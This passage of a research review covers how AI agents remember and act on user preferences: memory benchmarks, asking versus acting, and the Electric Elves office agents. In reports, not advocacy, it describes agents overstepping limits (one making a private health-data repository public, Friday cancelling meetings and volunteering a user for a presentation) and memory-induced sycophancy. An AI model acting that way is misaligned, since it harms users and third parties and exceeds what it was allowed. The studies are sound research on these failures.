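| Output of the best rival memory system | 48.9% | 43.8% |
| HabitusMem records | 53.7% | 48.4% |
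| The same kind of memory as plain text, without the three extra fields | 52.4% | 46.5% |
| HabitusMem records written without seeing the request | 40.0% | 33.9% |
| The full history | 56.9% | 52.7% |

HabitusMem outperformed every other memory system but did not outperform the full history, which was about 60 times as long. With the two answering models, evidence, scope and status together added only 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points over plain text. Hiding the request from the writer lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points with both models, and Qwen then scored lower than it did with no memory.

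When Lu and colleagues showed the request to a writer they hadn't trained, accuracy rose by less than two points. The writer also had to learn from examples which preference a request depends on. Most of HabitusMem's advantage thus seems to come from choosing the right entries for each decision, and much less from labelling them.

The fields also did not make agents more dependable in VitaBench 2.0, where agents use tools for tasks such as having a particular dog food delivered to the user's home. With Qwen, HabitusMem succeeded in all four attempts on 13.1% of tasks, compared with 17.3% for the plain-text version, although HabitusMem's average score was slightly higher. With DeepSeek, the two versions did not differ significantly.

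### Probes of scope, retraction and gifts

Averages over thousands of questions could hide a benefit in the few cases where scope or status decides the answer. Lu and colleagues therefore wrote 90 short probes on ten topics, with several versions of each history that differ in a single detail. In five of the nine conditions, all the systems got every answer right. The table shows scores out of ten for the other four.

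| Condition | With fields, Qwen | With fields, DeepSeek | Plain text, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference applies only with the user's partner, and the user is alone | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| A newer preference has replaced the old one | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| The user has retracted the preference | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The user bought the item as a gift | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scope field may have helped Qwen, though the difference was only three answers out of ten. DeepSeek received records that stated the limit correctly in all ten cases but ignored it in eight.

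Results were worst for retractions. The writer marked all ten, but the answering models still used the withdrawn preference in nearly every case. A retraction is unusual because it needn't make the preference less likely to be true. In one PersonaMem-v2 case, a user asks the assistant to forget that they love modernist architecture, though they may love it as much as ever. The agent can remain confident of the preference but no longer has permission to use it, so a retraction belongs with the permissions that Tang and colleagues would keep in a separate ledger. Ordinary code could then remove the record before the answering model reads the memory.

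Lu and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the record of a withdrawn preference visible to the model that answers the user. In the architecture case, the model used this record to reject three answers that mentioned the preference. But the test had supplied those answers, and a model that writes its own reply is unlikely to mention a preference it has never seen. Only the part of the system that infers preferences from old conversations needs the record, so that it doesn't infer the same preference again.

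The gift scores look just as bad, but the probe is flawed. In one version, the user says they have really got into jasmine tea, buys some for their sister's birthday, and then asks what to pick up for themselves. The answer key counts jasmine tea as wrong and "something completely new" as right. But the user's opening remark is good evidence of their own taste, and buying the tea as a gift doesn't change that. All ten records correctly described the purchase as a gift. A fair probe would leave out the opening remark, so that the gift was the only evidence.

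### Preferences that an agent recalls but doesn't use

The retraction probes caught models using a preference they should have left alone. More often, perhaps, an assistant knows something relevant and does nothing with it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, measured this by testing recall and use of the same preference separately. They took 1,000 preferences of 50 simulated users and placed each in a conversation in one of three ways. For hay fever, the user either

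- says that they get it every spring,
- asks for help with an email that happens to mention sneezing and meeting at a tea house instead of the park, or
- describes watery eyes on windy days with blossom and asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy.

In the *Know* test, the model must then answer the direct question "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the *Act* test, it must suggest a location and packing list for a spring picnic. A reply passes the Act test if a judge finds that it takes the preference into account more than a reply from the same model without memory does.

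Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99% of the preferences that users stated outright, 80% of those it had to infer from a conversation on a related topic, and 49% of those mentioned in passing during another task. It acted on about two thirds of the preferences it could recall, and none of the other 15 systems did better. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% when given the whole history and 55% when using Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations.

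Feng and colleagues then investigated why, in 722 cases, the version with Mem0 had recalled a preference without acting on it. They first repeated the request with the original conversation attached, which fixed 31% of the failures, so in those cases Mem0 had not found the right material. Attaching the preference as a plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", fixed another 53%. In the remaining 16%, the model ignored the preference even when it was stated this way. Since they repeated only failed cases, some might have passed on any second attempt with a different prompt. Even so, the result fits the HabitusMem experiments, where an answering model also did better once another model had worked out what mattered for the request.

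The systems used health and medical preferences least, followed by preferences about therapy and emotions, although they recalled the latter best of all. An agent that overlooks a nut allergy does far more harm than one that overlooks a favourite cuisine, so under the earlier decision formula it should take the most care to consider entries like the allergy. Leaving out emotional matters may sometimes be tactful, though, since a user who once mentioned panic attacks may not want to read about them in a reply about a meeting agenda.

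The Act test can't reward such restraint, because the preference should matter in every scenario. An agent that worked everything it knew into every reply would probably score well.

### Preferences applied outside their scope

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, test for the opposite error, in which a remembered preference influences an answer it shouldn't. They treat this as a form of sycophancy, language models' tendency to go along with a user's views at the expense of accuracy. In one example, a user who usually wants the cheapest way to travel asks about a trip with tired parents and a painful knee. The right answer is a direct or accessible route. In another, a user with a fond association with Sydney asks for the capital of Australia.

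On factual questions, every memory system tested made the answers worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 74% right with no memory and 56% to 63% with a memory system. The share of answers that followed the misleading memory rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. A user's preference is not evidence about which city is a capital, so an agent should give it no weight when answering that kind of question.

The results on scope are harder to read. The table shows how DeepSeek-V4-Flash did on questions like the one about the trip.

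| What the model received | Right answers | Answers that misapplied the preference |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 79% | 17% |
| Notes from A-Mem | 83% | 15% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 28% | 21% |
| Notes from LightMem | 33% | 20% |

Mem0 lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points, but misapplied preferences became only 4 points more common, so most of the extra errors must be of another kind. Perhaps Mem0 left out details of the current trip, such as the painful knee, and the model gave a vague or unsuitable answer. Judged by accuracy alone, this would have looked like a sycophancy problem.

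Xiang and colleagues also tried telling the model to use memory only when appropriate. When a remembered preference conflicted with evidence and the model had the full conversation, accuracy rose by 32 points. But in tasks where the user wanted a personal recommendation, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points. The instruction made the model less likely to use any preference, without making it much better at identifying which ones applied. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse still, lowering average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system.

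### Personal habits that change settings at work

A user can see a bad travel suggestion and reject it, but is much less likely to notice when a preference changes a setting in a tool that the agent operates for them. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents 105 scenarios in which an agent does professional work for someone whose memory file describes only their private life. In one, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue using a tool that offers a "quick" or a "comprehensive" check of the data. People who skim novels are presumably about as likely as anyone else to want a careful check of a catalogue, so the habit shouldn't affect the agent's choice.

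Dabas and colleagues ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral ones, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience, thrift or a relaxed attitude to risk. They counted how many of the important settings moved from the no-memory choice to a worse one. Across eight models, neutral memories worsened an average of 5% to 12% of these settings, compared with 38% to 83% for memories that showed a trait.

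These figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. A language model rewrote each scenario several times to strengthen the effect on GPT-5.2, and the benchmark uses the version with the largest effect. The memories also tended to share words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". To test how much this mattered, Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios about the same trait, so that no words matched. The excess over neutral memories fell from 74 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. Matching words therefore accounted for only part of the effect, though a larger part for GPT-5.4.

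The effect persisted when three existing memory systems, including Mem0, decided what to store. They often dropped the personal context and kept the preference as a general rule. For example, a system might turn "skims novels" into "prefers quick results". The agent could be confident in the original entry, which was accurate, but the rewritten one is an over-inference about scope because it extends a reading habit to the user's whole life.

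Real tools have settings of this kind too. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 10% as vulnerable. Dabas and colleagues produced the effect in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tested and in 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, an agent working for a user with a relaxed attitude to risk made a private repository public, although it contained code covered by health privacy rules.

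Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem. The experiment suggests another safeguard, in which an agent could choose the settings for a consequential action twice, once with the user's preferences and once without, and show the user any important setting that differs. This would roughly double the computation for those actions, but the user would see that a preference changed the setting and could say whether it applies.

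## Experiments on agents that choose between asking and acting

An agent can learn a preference by asking before it acts, or by acting and letting the user correct it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated users whose preferences changed partway through the test.

### Asking first and learning from correction

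For each request, the PAHF agent first searches its notes about the user. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks one question and saves the answer. It then acts, and if the result is wrong, the user says so and the agent revises its notes.

In one example, Kate asks for her favourite drink, and the agent asks what it is and learns it is Coke. The next day she is sleepy and the agent brings Coke again, so she explains that she prefers tea when sleepy. The agent had applied the first preference too broadly. On the third day it brings tea, but Kate has switched to coffee, and the agent finds out only because she tells it.

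Liang and colleagues tested this with a household robot that fetched and put away objects for 40 simulated users, and with a shopping agent that chose one of three products, or none, for 20 others. GPT-4o ran the agents. The test had four phases:

1. The agent starts with no notes and learns from questions and corrections.
2. It does new tasks for the same users without any feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agent repeats the tasks from phase 1 with feedback.
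4. It does a second set of test tasks under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

The table gives success rates in the two test phases.

| Agent | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks beforehand only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from correction only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
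| Does both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot tasks, the agent that only asked beforehand did worse than an agent with no memory. Once it had a note that seemed to answer the request, it rarely asked again, even though the note was out of date. The result was almost the same with GPT-4.1 as the agent (35.1%, against 44.8% with no memory).

The shopping agent did recover, at least partly. It scored 56.0% after the change, about twice the score of the agent with no memory. This may be because each product has several features and the agent can ask only one question per task. Its notes would often have gaps, and asking about them would reveal some of the new preferences.

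Comparing the robot result with an agent that has no memory also makes the result look somewhat worse than it is. The agent without memory has to guess, and its score rose by 12.5 points after the preferences changed, presumably because the new preferences were more ordinary. For example, one user first wanted herbal tea when drowsy and later wanted an energy drink. Still, the agent that only asked beforehand scored 18 points lower than it had before the change.

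The problem is how this agent treats its notes, which are short sentences with no confidence attached. An example in its instructions shows it acting on a stored favourite drink without asking. Liang and colleagues prove that an agent that ignores corrections will keep making mistakes after a preference changes, but they assume that the agent never finds a reason to ask. An agent whose confidence in a note fell as the note aged, or that occasionally checked a note it was sure of, would eventually ask about the drink again.

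Agents in these tests improved mostly through corrections. Adding questions raised success rates by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. Questions helped more at the start of phase 1, when agents that asked made fewer mistakes. An agent that learns only from corrections has to make a mistake first, which is tolerable if it brings the wrong drink but not if it books the wrong non-refundable flight.

### Estimating what a question is worth

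PAHF's decision to ask doesn't depend on how much a mistake would matter. Two other systems use the calculation described earlier to estimate the value of asking, and both rely on a language model for the probabilities.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the model write a probability for each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, the model predicts the possible answers and writes new probabilities as if it had received each one. The system uses these probabilities to calculate the value of each question. It asks the most valuable one, or acts if no question's value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking.

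Dong and colleagues tested their method on four tasks: identifying an animal from a set of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose, and buying a product from a vague request. They compared it with agents that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. Although the researchers tuned these other agents, their method matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions.

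The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's average scores on the animal and disease tasks combined. A correct diagnosis was worth 10 points and a correct animal was worth 1.

| Cost of each question | Value-based agent | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (asks until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (asks until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always asks five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (asks until 50% confident) |
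| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

The best rival to the value-based agent changes as the penalty for asking rises, so a designer who picks one threshold in advance will often pick badly. In the last row, the value-based agent did worse than the agent that never asks. It asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the penalty, so with accurate probabilities it should do at least as well on average. It probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

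Dong and colleagues checked calibration by comparing the probability of the model's top guess with how often that guess was right. The models were reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diseases, where a right answer was worth most. The check didn't cover the probabilities of the other possibilities or the predicted answers, which also affect the value of a question.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that also accounts for the information it can gain by acting, since a user who gets the wrong answer may correct it by saying what they meant. In the main test, REVOIR answers ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions.

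REVOIR has a language model propose five things the user might mean and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then divides each score by the total. If two versions of the film both scored 10 and the other readings scored 0, each version would get 50%, even if nine people in ten who ask this question mean the 1947 original. REVOIR also sets the chance that the user will correct a wrong answer at one minus the largest share.

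The main results compare final answers and numbers of questions. They don't show how often a reading with a given share was right, so a 50% share may not mean a 50% chance of being right.

The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini playing the users. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. An agent that was shown the right answer and rephrased it scored 0.62, so 0.62 is roughly the highest score to expect.

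| Method | Questions, if the user can't correct | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Reasons freely about whether to ask | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Asks until sure enough of the meaning | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 0.56 |

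REVOIR's main advantage is that it interrupts users less. When users could correct it, the version with the smallest budget scored within 0.004 of the agent that reasoned freely, with fewer than half as many questions and corrections. The agent that asked until it was sure got its probabilities the same way as REVOIR, so the difference between those two comes from the decision rule. That agent kept trying to clarify the user's meaning even when doing so would hardly have changed the answer.

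Sometimes an agent can avoid asking a clarifying question by answering every meaning of the request. Asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. When it answered directly with more reasoning, it outscored all the methods that asked questions. However, the scoring didn't penalise long answers, and this approach is harder to use when the agent has to act, since a booking assistant can list several hotels but usually has to book one.

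Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. For unfamiliar users, it satisfied 49.5% of preferences, about the same as an agent that always asked, with roughly one eleventh as many questions. When REVOIR also saw examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0%. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. The examples account for 6.5 points of REVOIR's lead of about 12 points over that agent.

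### Remembering how a user wants to be asked

In both value-based systems, the designers set the penalty for asking a question. A real user's willingness to answer questions is a preference like any other, which may apply only in some situations and may change over time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn *interaction preferences*, such as whether to confirm before acting, how much to explain, and how to ask for missing information.

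The MemPABench benchmark has four simulated users based on characters from the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with the names changed. Each user has 14 interaction preferences, some of which differ between work and private life. The users never state their preferences as rules and only react to what the agent does. Over 99 sessions, each user changes five settings after something goes wrong, such as the agent sending a message too early.

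Afterwards, the agent has to pick the right setting for each preference. Random choice would be right 45.2% of the time, and agents with no memory were right 49.6% of the time. Three memory systems that search past conversations did no better, at about 50%. A file of notes that the agent reads in full every time raised accuracy to 59.2%. When Li and colleagues told the agents the right setting, every model picked it at least 96% of the time.

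The searching systems fail because they look for text that resembles the user's current message. A request to arrange a meeting brings up earlier meetings, but not the user's complaint about being asked the same thing twice. In a sample of test sessions, these systems had given the model a relevant interaction preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. In the two cases Li and colleagues traced in detail, all three systems had stored the preference but failed to retrieve it. An agent should therefore keep such preferences where it will always read them.

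Agents with the file did worse than agents with no memory on preferences that differed between work and private life, getting both settings right in 14.4% of cases compared with 21.8%. For example, one user wanted the agent to handle one task at a time in private life, and the file recorded this as a general rule. Most of the models then followed the rule at work, where the user wanted the agent to organise several topics together.

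Even when agents were told that a user wanted them to gather missing facts through a series of questions, they often asked too few and filled the gaps with assumptions. None of the benchmark's five measures counts questions, so it doesn't show how many interruptions a better memory would prevent.

### Whether help is needed and whether it is welcome

A user may need help and still not want it at that moment. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate these two things separately for an agent that decides whether to offer help unprompted. The agent makes an offer if

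chance of acceptance ≥ F / (F + chance of need × M)

where F is the cost of an unwanted offer and M the cost of missing a chance to help. If the two costs are equal and the user certainly needs help, the agent makes an offer when acceptance is at least 50% likely. If there is only a 25% chance that the user needs help, acceptance has to be at least 80% likely. When the estimate is close to the threshold, the model reasons at greater length before deciding.

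This is the earlier threshold for acting, with the gain multiplied by the chance that help is needed. People are more likely to accept help when they need it, so if the estimate of acceptance already takes this into account, the rule counts the need for help twice.

Fu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use the rule and tested it on 233 clips of user activity in coding, writing and daily life. The model's offers were unwanted 22.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4o and 50.2% for an earlier agent trained for this benchmark. (The abstract gives the reduction in false alarms as 22.78%, which doesn't match these figures.) The model also caught 98.9% of the chances to help.

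Much of the improvement over the earlier agent came from using a newer model. Without PRISM, the same model made unwanted offers 26.7% of the time, not much more often than with it, but it missed about a quarter of the chances to help.

In another experiment, the adaptive threshold did worse than a fixed threshold of 50% when the estimates of need were uncalibrated. It caught 72.4% of the chances to help, compared with 92.4% for the fixed threshold, and 31.7% of its offers were unwanted, compared with 28.2%. Separating need from acceptance is therefore worthwhile only if the agent can estimate need well.

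Three language models voted on whether the user needed help and would probably accept each of these offers. No user accepted or refused one. The models' verdicts matched the consensus of human volunteers on 89.1% of 229 events, but the volunteers were also judging situations they were not in.

### Pausing for people with real preferences

*Morae* (2025) presents an agent that operates websites for blind and low-vision users, and tests it with people who had a stake in the choices. In an earlier field study, one participant asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water, and it picked one of several equally cheap products without mentioning the other flavours or the better-rated options. The agent in *Morae* looks for such choices on the page and pauses so that the user can decide. In a study on real websites, blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks with it than with other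 agents, including OpenAI's Operator, and chose options that better suited their preferences.

Pausing to ask probably helps blind users more than most others. A sighted shopper can glance at the screen and see that there were other flavours, while a blind shopper may never learn that there was a choice. By pausing, the agent also informs the user about the options, and none of the experiments with simulated users measured that benefit.

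### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users get annoyed only if they are programmed to, so designers have to guess how much a question bothers people, and that guess helps determine when the agent asks. Dong and colleagues penalize the tenth question as much as the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize only words beyond a budget, so a short question carries no penalty even if it is badly timed. To measure how much questions bother people, researchers would have to randomly vary the number of questions real users are asked and see who gets irritated or gives up.

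Another gap is careless answers that look like real ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an inattentive user who replied to a fifth of questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR coped well, but those remarks show that the user hasn't answered, whereas a real user may tap "yes" without reading the question. Suppose an agent is 75% confident that a traveller wants the hotel near the venue, and that one traveller in five says yes to anything while the rest answer accurately. After a "yes", its confidence should be 94%, but an agent that trusts every answer will record the preference as certain.

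Users may also fail to correct mistakes. PAHF's simulated users point out every error, so the agent can take silence as approval. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to read logged conversations and decide whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People would have accepted 10 of 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, including some that conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. An agent that relies on corrections would learn nothing from those mistakes.

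Li and colleagues come closest to simulating how trust develops over months. Their simulated users remember past annoyances and may react more sharply the third time an agent makes the same mistake. But the same language model played the users and rated how well the agents had met their preferences, and the users came back for all 99 sessions whatever the agent had done. A real user might switch the agent off after one message sent too early, or approve a booking without looking after fifty good ones.

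## Deployed assistants and their developers' rules

Programs that act on learned preferences are much older than language models, and their designers faced many of the same problems. In the early 1990s, researchers at the MIT Media Lab built one agent that filed a user's email and another that answered meeting invitations. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes how these agents used a confidence score to decide whether to act, make a suggestion or do nothing.

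### Thresholds that the user sets

The calendar agent stored every invitation along with what the user did about it. For each new invitation, it looked up the five most similar past ones, giving more weight to the details that had best predicted the user's actions. It then predicted an action and calculated its confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d₁ / n₁) / (d₂ / n₂)) × n / 5

Here n₁ is the number of those five invitations that the user answered in the predicted way, and d₁ is the distance to the closest of them. A smaller distance means greater similarity. The terms n₂ and d₂ are the corresponding figures for invitations that the user answered differently, and n is how many of the five were similar enough to count. Suppose the user accepted four of the five, the closest at a distance of 2, and declined the other, at a distance of 4. The agent then predicts that the user will accept, with a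 confidence of 1 − (2/4)/(4/1) = 87.5%.

The user set two thresholds for this score. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent offered its prediction as a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and added the action to a report the user could read later. Each type of action had its own thresholds, so a user could require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. The decision formula given earlier also sets a higher threshold for such actions, but it calculates the threshold from gains and losses, while Maes and Kozierok left it to the user's judgement. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, add that a user might let the agent act alone only for meetings at least a certain time away, which would leave time to undo a mistake.

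The score is not a probability. An agent whose memory held only five invitations, all similar and all accepted, would be 100% confident about the sixth, whereas the earlier formula for estimating a share, (k + 1) / (n + 2), gives 86%. The score also ignores the age of examples, although the agent deleted the oldest one when its memory was full. Kozierok and Maes warn that old entries may reflect habits that have since changed, and they list gradually reducing the weight of entries as they age as something to test later. They also wanted users to be able to tell the agent that part of their recent behaviour would soon stop being a good guide. For example, a new university timetable changes which hours suit someone but probably not their more general preferences.

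The source of the evidence also caused problems. Users could teach the email agent by inventing an example, such as a message from a particular sender, and dragging it into a folder. Maes and Kozierok had not settled how much such an example should count compared with things the user had really done. When a user accepted a suggestion, the calendar agent recorded it as if the user had chosen the action unprompted. An accepted suggestion, like an accepted default, is weaker evidence than an independent choice, so the agent could become more confident partly because of its own advice.

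The agent handled corrections better. After a wrong prediction, it explained its reasoning and asked whether it had misjudged the importance of a person or a topic. If the user declined a meeting because the topic was irrelevant, the agent lowered its rating of the topic but not of the organiser. An agent that records only that the user declined can't tell which of its beliefs was wrong.

Kozierok and Maes tested seven calendar agents on several months of invented invitations and responses. Wrong predictions became rarer over time. The agents' confidence rose for right predictions and stayed low for wrong ones, at least for simulated people with fairly regular habits. The scores could still be miscalibrated. If an agent gave every right prediction a score of 60% and every wrong one 20%, the predictions scored at 60% would be right every time.

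Kozierok and Maes planned to help users choose thresholds by showing them a graph of the agent's past predictions, with the confidence and outcome of each. This is a good way to use an uncalibrated score, because the user can see the level above which mistakes stop. But it takes many predictions to be sure of that level. An agent that is wrong one time in ten above the threshold still has a 35% chance of getting ten predictions in a row right.

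Maes and Kozierok also saw a benefit in the agent's slow start. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had argued that a sophisticated, autonomous agent would leave users feeling they had lost control. An agent that begins with little ability gives its user time to learn how it decides, and it can justify a suggestion by pointing to similar past occasions. But it also gives little help at first. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on a 1994 article by Maes, lists advice from other agents as an additional source of learning. Such advice is based on other people's behaviour, so it works like a better-informed default.

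### Four mistakes in a real office

Maes and Kozierok reported results only from simulated users. In the Electric Elves project, researchers at the University of Southern California used agents in their own daily work. Each member of the group had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2002).

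In the first version, Friday recorded about a dozen details of each decision and asked the user both what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules. One predicted the action the user would prefer, and the other predicted whether the user would want Friday to act alone, so Friday inferred its permissions in the same way as it inferred the user's preferences.

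Early tests went well. But when the second tree left a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday acted on its own if the user hadn't replied within five minutes. When they ran this version around the clock, its failures included these:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
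- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. It had over-generalised from a few examples, and then the time limit ran out.

Two of these mistakes happened because Friday treated silence as a reason to act. The time limit applied only to decisions that Friday had learned to leave to the user, which were presumably the ones where it was least reliable. A user who hasn't replied may be driving or talking to someone, so the agent can't infer from silence which action the user wants.

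The 50 delays are a different problem, because Friday was applying a learned rule correctly. The user may well have wanted a single five-minute delay, but almost 50 of them added up to about four hours, and nothing in the rule covered the nuisance to everyone else. Even an agent that knew its user's preference for each delay perfectly could have made this mistake.

### Planning for a user who may not reply

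Scerri and colleagues thought decision trees might have learned to avoid these mistakes, but only from a very large amount of data. They replaced the trees with a planner that weighed how harmful errors would be. The new Friday could ask, postpone the meeting to give the user more time, ask again, and only then decide, instead of choosing once between asking and acting.

To value such a plan, the researchers start with the quality of the final decision and subtract the cost of keeping people waiting and the cost of any postponement. They then average the result over the times at which the user might reply. For example, suppose (with invented figures) that the user's own decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth −5 on average, because it might wrongly cancel something. The user has a 40% chance of replying before the meeting starts. Postponing costs 2 and gives a user who hasn't replied a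 70% chance of doing so. If waiting is otherwise free, the plans compare as follows:

- Acting at once is worth −5.
- Asking and then acting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.
- Asking, postponing, asking again and then acting is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5) = 6.1.

Postponing is worthwhile here because it does much less harm than a bad decision. The first version of Friday could also postpone meetings, but it had no way to account for the extra time this would give the user to answer.

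The table gives some of the values Scerri and colleagues calculated for their own office, assuming the user stays in one place. The user participates actively in the small meeting and passively in the large one.

| Meeting and user's location | Friday decides alone | Friday asks, then decides | Friday asks, postpones, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
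| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking is worth a lot when the user is in the office, but nothing when the user is away and the meeting is large. Waiting indefinitely for an answer, as Friday originally did, was worth −277 at best. The right plan therefore depends on how well Friday knows the user, how likely the user is to reply, and how many people are waiting.

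The researchers chose these costs themselves instead of having Friday learn them from its users, and they also wrote some fixed rules into the planner. Friday could never postpone a meeting more than three times, which prevented another run of 50 delays. Contacting a user by mobile phone counted as a bigger interruption than opening a window on their computer. The planner also assumed that any answer from the user was correct.

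The penalties for actions such as postponing a meeting were a matter of judgement, so Scerri and colleagues checked how much they affected Friday's behaviour. As they raised the penalty for postponing, Friday at first asked the user in more situations and then in fewer. When the penalty is low, Friday can postpone without asking because a mistake does little harm. When it is very high, postponing is almost certainly wrong, so Friday can decide against it without asking. In between, either choice could be a serious mistake, so the user's answer is most useful, as in the earlier formula for the value of asking.

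Small changes to the chosen costs made little difference. But when the researchers varied the value of a meeting held without the user, they found ranges in which a small change greatly altered Friday's behaviour. A developer who guesses such a value could therefore get an agent that asks far too often or hardly ever, even if its beliefs about the user are accurate.

Some decisions need less planning. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would present at the group's research meetings. The stakes and the pattern of bids were similar each time, so the researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code that gave the team leader a chance to choose and then let the agent decide. On records of three past auctions, this code closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the planner. Such a simple rule works only where the stakes hardly vary, and they vary more for meetings and travel bookings.

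### Rules that users added themselves

Some users wanted a guarantee that Friday would leave certain decisions to them, so Scerri and colleagues gave them a tool for adding rules that the planner had to obey. The rules could forbid actions or require them. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. A user who knew they would always answer Friday when they were in their office at the time of a meeting could also forbid it to act alone then.

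These rules applied regardless of Friday's estimates, like the permission ledger that Tang and colleagues propose. If a user ruled out lunchtime meetings, Friday also had to avoid any earlier step that might lead to one. This design is safer than the original decision tree for permissions, which could apply a user's "yes" about one meeting to another that only looked similar.

A rule can go out of date like any other explicit preference. Someone who forbids lunchtime meetings because they have a regular lunch appointment may forget the rule when the appointment ends. The assistant Friday would then keep avoiding lunchtime, and the user might never notice that they were missing better meeting times. An agent shouldn't drop such a rule because it is old, but it could occasionally remind the user that the rule exists.

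### Seven months of use

Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of these meetings were delayed or cancelled. The agent usually made at least half of the delays by itself, and people made the rest. The agent also chose the speaker in five of the seven presentation auctions, and people stepped in for the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

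Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated any of the four mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly minor, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early. Friday ordered so many lunches that the owner of a local sandwich shop talked about marketing to computers, and group members now sent very few emails about delayed meetings.

This is good evidence that the new design avoided the worst failures of the old one, but weaker evidence that it made good decisions in general. The developers were among the users, so they knew the system's weaknesses and had reason to be patient with it. They counted the delays Friday made by itself, but not how many of those the users would have chosen. They note that user feedback is too subjective to show whether the agents' decisions were the best possible.

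The agents also changed how people behaved. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. An agent that learned from arrival times would infer that these users like to be early, when they were trying to stop it from interfering. The agent would have partly caused the behaviour, as with the diner whose tastes followed the assistant's menus.

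Friday tracked users' locations to estimate whether they would make it to meetings, and posted the locations on a web page. Colleagues found the page useful, but users felt they had less privacy. An agent can often improve its confidence by collecting more data, but a user may reasonably prefer a less accurate agent that knows less about them. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, lists privacy and office social norms among its main lessons, along with the question of when agents should act alone.

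### A daily-planning agent that starts the conversation

A more recent field study, *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026), tested PITCH, a language-model agent that contacted users without waiting for a request. Twelve graduate students used it for two weeks. Each morning it asked about their plans for the day, and each evening it asked how the plans had gone, for a total of 336 conversations.

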